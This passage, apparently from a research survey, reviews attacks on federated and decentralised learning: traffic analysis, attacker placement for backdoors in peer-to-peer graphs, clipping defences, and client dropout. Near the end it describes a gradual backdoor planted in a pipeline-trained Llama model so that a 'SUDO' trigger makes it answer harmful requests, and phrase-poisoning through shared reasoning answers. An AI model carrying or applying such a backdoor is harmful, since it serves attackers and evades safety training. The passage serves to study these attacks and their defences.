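Convolutional models needed an average of 216 megabits per second and recurrent models 384, so an attacker who mistakes a convolutional model for a recurrent one presumably leaves the client too much bandwidth. The opposite mistake caused a longer delay than correct identification but raised the attacker's cost by 167 percent.

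These savings matter little to someone who controls the access point and can block everything with no extra effort. They also may not apply to jamming. When the server waited for every client in FLINT's jamming tests, both types of model were delayed by almost the same percentage, so telling them apart would have helped the attacker little.

### Padding and random timing

A client can hide the size of its updates by padding them to a fixed length. Shuvo and colleagues compressed updates where possible and then padded them to 5 or 10 megabytes. This increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent, but FLINT still identified 79.8 percent of the samples correctly.

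| Model | Identified with 5 MB updates | Identified with 10 MB updates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0% | 85.2% |
| Recurrent | 100% | 100% |

Padding does not change the timing of the rounds, which is probably why it did nothing to disguise the recurrent models. Defences that also change the timing can work better, but they add overhead. Liu and colleagues cite Walkie-Talkie, a defence for web browsing that used about 31 percent more bandwidth and increased delays by 34 percent.

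Random delays slow training especially when the server waits for every client. Suppose three clients finish training together and each waits a random time of up to a minute before uploading. The longest of the three waits averages 45 seconds. A normal round with FLINT's convolutional model took 44 seconds, so the delays would roughly double the length of a round.

*FLARE* lists secure aggregation among the possible defences. Secure aggregation hides the values in each client's update, but this observer never sees those values and could still recognise the pattern of the clients' uploads.

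None of these measures hides which clients take part. Hiding this would also require dummy uploads from the clients the server hasn't selected. Severi and colleagues' experiments used ten of 60 clients in each round, so dummy uploads would increase the data sent sixfold. For radio links, Xie and colleagues propose hiding the transmissions themselves with a friendly jammer that sends noise towards the eavesdropper. The noise also interferes with reception at the server, which slows uploads.

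## Networks without a server: the attacker's place in the graph

In peer-to-peer federated learning, no server combines the updates. Each client trains on its own data, exchanges updates with a few other clients, called its neighbours, and averages what it receives with its own. Every client therefore has its own version of the model, and information from distant clients reaches it only after several rounds of averaging. Hospitals could train together this way without agreeing on who runs a server. Removing the server removes the most powerful position for an attacker, but it makes some clients much more influential than others.

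A federated learning network without a server has a learning graph, which links clients that average each other's updates, and a communication graph, which links machines that pass messages to each other. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* keeps the two separate. In its system, updates travel over GossipSub, a protocol also used by Ethereum, in which a client publishes a message to a channel and other machines relay it to the subscribers. If A learns from B but not from C, and B's update passes through C on its way to A, C might still be able to drop it. Because GossipSub spreads messages through a mesh, C would probably have to block other routes as well.

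### One attacker at the hub or at the edge

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use an averaging rule that suits a small example. If clients i and j are neighbours and have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours in all, each gives the other's model the weight

1 / (1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

and gives its own model whatever weight remains. Suppose a hub has four neighbours, A, B, C and D, who are linked only to the hub. Every link then has a weight of 1/5. The hub gives its own model 1/5 and the edge clients give theirs 4/5.

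Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, and honest clients do no training. One malicious client ignores everything it receives and always sends 10.

| Malicious client | Round | Hub | Each honest edge client | Average of the honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1 | malicious | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hub | 2 | malicious | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

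The malicious hub reaches all four honest clients in the first round. If A is malicious instead, its influence reaches B, C and D only in the second round, after the hub has diluted it. An honest hub can also defend itself better than an edge client can. In the first round it has the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and their median is 0. An edge client has only two values, its own and the hub's, so it has no majority to rely on.

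If a central server accepts a false update, the update reaches every client in the next global model. Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that the attacker's position among the clients therefore does not matter.

### Three attackers among sixty clients

The main experiments in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* simulated 60 clients, each with 5,200 handwritten digits from EMNIST. Three malicious clients (5 percent) added a trigger to half their images, labelled those images "2", and multiplied their updates by 10. The experiments compared three kinds of learning graph.

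| Graph | Structure | Links | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Random links | 166 | 5.5 |
| Watts–Strogatz | A "small world", with close-knit groups and short paths | 360 | 12 |
| Barabási–Albert | "Scale-free", with a few highly connected hubs | 576 | 19.2 |

They also compared ways of choosing which clients to compromise. The simplest is degree, the number of neighbours. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, gives a client a high score if other high-scoring clients link to it. Two further measures depend on the links among a client's neighbours. For a client with n neighbours and t links among them,

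effective network size = n − 2t/n

clustering coefficient = 2t / (n(n − 1))

If a client has four neighbours that are not linked to each other, its effective network size is 4 and its clustering coefficient is 0. If all six possible links between the neighbours exist, both measures are 1. Effective network size is therefore higher for clients that bridge separate groups, while the clustering coefficient is higher for clients inside a close-knit group.

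On the small-world graph, choosing the attacking clients by degree, PageRank or effective network size made the backdoor about twice as successful as choosing them at random, while ordinary accuracy was in the low 90s. By the time accuracy reached 97 percent, the backdoor was highly successful wherever the attackers were. Good positions mainly helped the attack work sooner, which matters most if training stops early.

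Within 200 rounds, the backdoor worked about 99 percent of the time on all three graphs, and ordinary accuracy was at least 95 percent. The attack also succeeded on two other greyscale datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 test, three of 30 clients were malicious, and each poisoned only 0.5 percent of its images, or about eight. After 100 rounds, the backdoor worked close to 100 percent of the time.

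The researchers found that the scale-free graph was the most vulnerable and attributed this to its hubs. However, that graph also had more than three times as many links as the random graph, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hubs from the effect of more links.

An attacker may not know the whole graph. In another test, the attacker could see and choose from only 20 percent of the clients, a group of 12 within three steps of a random starting point. The attack was weaker at first when data were IID, but its final success rate was 98 percent, compared with 99 percent for an attacker who saw the whole graph. The small difference is unsurprising, since even randomly placed attackers eventually succeeded.

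The paper's introduction says that an attacker can amplify the backdoor by causing network failures. In the experiment, however, each client lost up to six links at random, which helped the attack only early in training. Suppose a client has 12 neighbours, one of them malicious, and weights all updates equally, including its own. The malicious update has a weight of 1/13. If six random links fail, it arrives half the time with a weight of 1/7, so its average weight is 1/14, almost the same as before. The failures probably helped because they slowed honest learning, which gave the attackers more rounds before the model reached a given accuracy. An attacker who deliberately blocked six honest neighbours would raise the malicious weight to 1/7 in every round, but the experiments did not test this.

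### Why one clipping limit is not enough

Neither of two standard defences worked well when adapted to the peer-to-peer setting with 10 percent of clients malicious. The trimmed mean left the backdoor's success rate at 100 percent. Norm clipping with one limit for all updates, including the client's own, either failed to stop the backdoor or slowed learning too much. A limit of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success rate to 40 percent but greatly lowered ordinary accuracy. Limits of 0.5 and 1 harmed accuracy less but gave little protection, and with a limit of 0.05 the model did not converge.

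A single limit restricts a client's own update, which it can trust, as tightly as a stranger's. The researchers therefore set a limit of 1 for a client's own update and 0.1 for each neighbour's. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and ordinary accuracy was 96 percent.

Suppose a client has 12 neighbours, one of them malicious, and every update reaches its length limit. If all updates have the same limit, the client's own update and the malicious one each make up 1/13 of the total length, or 7.7 percent. If the limit is 1 for the client's own update and 0.1 for each neighbour's, the total length is 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2. The client's own update then makes up 45 percent of the total and the malicious one 4.5 percent.

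Clipping also means that clients learn less from each other. On CIFAR-10, the clients' models needed about 50 rounds to become similar enough for averaging to help, and strict clipping could prevent this, so the researchers left clipping off during those rounds. The defence still contained the backdoor within 200 rounds, but the attacker in that test did not scale up its updates, and smaller clipping limits lowered accuracy more.

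They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Such an attacker might choose rare inputs, which had defeated ordinary clipping in systems with a server. If a client has plenty of digits in its data, its own training can outweigh a false lesson about digits, but a client without any Welsh text has no data to counter a false lesson about Welsh.

### Choosing positions together

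Measures such as degree score each client separately, so they don't account for neighbours that two well-connected clients may share. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that spreads the attackers out. It gives each client a region of nearby clients and picks attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible. An extended version can then move attackers towards more central clients, depending on the structure of the graph. This version did more damage in most tests than random placement, spreading alone or choosing the most central clients.

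In September 2026, Gabrielli and Tolomei proposed a score for a whole set of attackers. Let W be the table of averaging weights. The entries of W², W multiplied by itself, give the influence of one client on another over two steps, and higher powers cover longer paths. For a set of malicious clients B, honest clients H and T rounds of training, the score is

Φ = (1/|H|) · Σ (W + W² + … + Wᵀ)ᵢₖ

where the sum runs over every honest client i and malicious client k. In the star example, two rounds give a score of 0.4 for the hub and 0.13 for an edge client. The ratio is about three instead of four because the formula assumes that the malicious client averages as well. To find a good set, the attacker adds the client that raises the score most until the set is full, then tries swapping members for outsiders. None of this requires training a model.

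The tests used 50 clients, five of them malicious, on graphs where each client had four to five neighbours on average. The table shows how often a backdoor worked after 30 rounds. "Score" refers to the version with swaps.

| Graph | Random | Degree | Spread out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of close-knit groups | 39% | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| Close-knit groups with more links between them | 41% | 39% | 46% | 45% |
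| Scale-free | 20% | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Uneven communities | 27% | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17% | 50% | 32% | 61% |
| Links between physically close clients | 32% | 29% | 36% | 49% |

Some of these averages are uncertain by ten points or more, but the pattern is clear. Choosing clients by degree works where some have many more neighbours than others, and spreading the attackers out works better where clients have similar numbers of neighbours. The scale-free graph was among the safest against random attackers and among the most vulnerable to well-placed ones. Since these graphs have similar numbers of links, the results also support the earlier explanation about hubs.

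Tests of defences can mislead if the attackers are badly placed. In the BALANCE defence, each client ignores neighbours' models that differ too much from its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published backdoor test with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and changed only the attackers' positions. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2 to 99.8 percent on a random graph and from 16.0 to 82.4 percent on a ring. Every client on a ring has two neighbours, so only the spacing between attackers can explain the second increase. Four adjacent attackers are linked to two honest clients, while four evenly spaced ones are linked to eight.

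*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of backdoor attacks in systems without a server, found that defences which worked on one graph often failed on others. Leading robust methods failed when 15 percent of clients were malicious and the data were non-IID.

These results assume that the attacker knows a graph that never changes and can compromise any client in it. A simulated network of moving vehicles gave more reassuring results. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise malicious safety messages. When a vehicle learned alone, poisoning a tenth of its data made the backdoor succeed over 90 percent of the time. When the vehicles averaged their models, poisoning ten of them produced an average success rate of barely 20 percent across the network, and the attacker needed to poison 70 of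 the 94 vehicles that held data to reach 90 percent. These attackers only poisoned data, so averaging diluted their influence, whereas those in the 60-client experiment also scaled up their updates.

### When a neighbour never comes back

If a client disappears from a serverless network, its neighbours have only its last model. Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied three clients that exchanged models in random pairs. One client left permanently after the fifth of 200 rounds. The others could keep its last model, discard it, or generate synthetic data to train a replacement client.

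To invent the data, they used either gradient inversion, which is normally an attack on privacy, or a variant called model inversion. Model inversion assumes that the lost client had nearly finished learning, and looks for data that would barely change the client's last model if it were trained on them. The table shows the clients' average accuracy with plain averaging.

| Data | Distribution | Keep or forget | Rebuild by model inversion | No dropout |
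|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | IID | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Wine | Different classes per client | 55% | 82% | 97% |
| Digits | IID | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Digits | Different classes per client | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Losing a client did little harm when the remaining clients had similar data, but a lot of harm when it was the only one with data from certain classes. The same pattern appears when an attacker drops chosen updates on their way to a server. In DJAM, a method that pulls each client's model towards its neighbours' models, keeping the lost client's last model could be worse than forgetting it. On IID wine data, accuracy was 53 percent when the remaining clients kept that model and 80 percent when they forgot it, because the outdated model kept pulling the other models towards it.

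Stępka and colleagues treat the dropout as a failure, but an attacker who permanently cut off a client would cause the same loss. The loss might also be harder to notice in a larger network, because no server logs every client's missing updates. Rebuilding the client is also risky, because if it was malicious, its replacement would start from a model that might contain a backdoor.

### Large models on volunteers' machines

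Volunteers training a large language model together may not have machines that can hold the whole model. They can instead use pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next machine. This differs from federated averaging, but a participant's position again determines what it can change.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, where it could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The attacker first trained its own copy of the model to answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO", changing only the second stage. During the joint training, it added a tenth of this change to the real stage every 25 steps, ten times. The finished model then answered 94 percent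 of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20 percent without an attack. After further safety training, the rate was still over 60 percent, although the same training erased a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once.

Detection is easier when an attacker disrupts training openly. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) placed verifier machines between the stages to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. They trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. When the malicious machines sent zeros instead of real results, the model's error rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without the verifiers but was 3.81 with them. The verifiers missed some subtler attacks on the gradients, but these raised the error only to between 3.89 and 3.99. The tests covered attacks meant to disrupt training, not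 gradual backdoors like the one above.

In another arrangement, each machine has a whole model and shares written answers to practice questions instead of updates. A program rewards answers that have the right format and final result, and each model learns from the rewarded ones. In *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), one of four machines submitted correct answers with an irrelevant phrase in the reasoning. Because the reward applied to the whole answer, the honest models learned the phrase too, and within about 40 rounds nearly all their answers contained it. Every machine received every answer, so the attacker's influence depended on its share of the answers, not its position in the network. Two defences, one that checked how probable an answer's wording was and one that used another language model as a judge, stopped every attack except the one that submitted correct but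 needlessly long answers.
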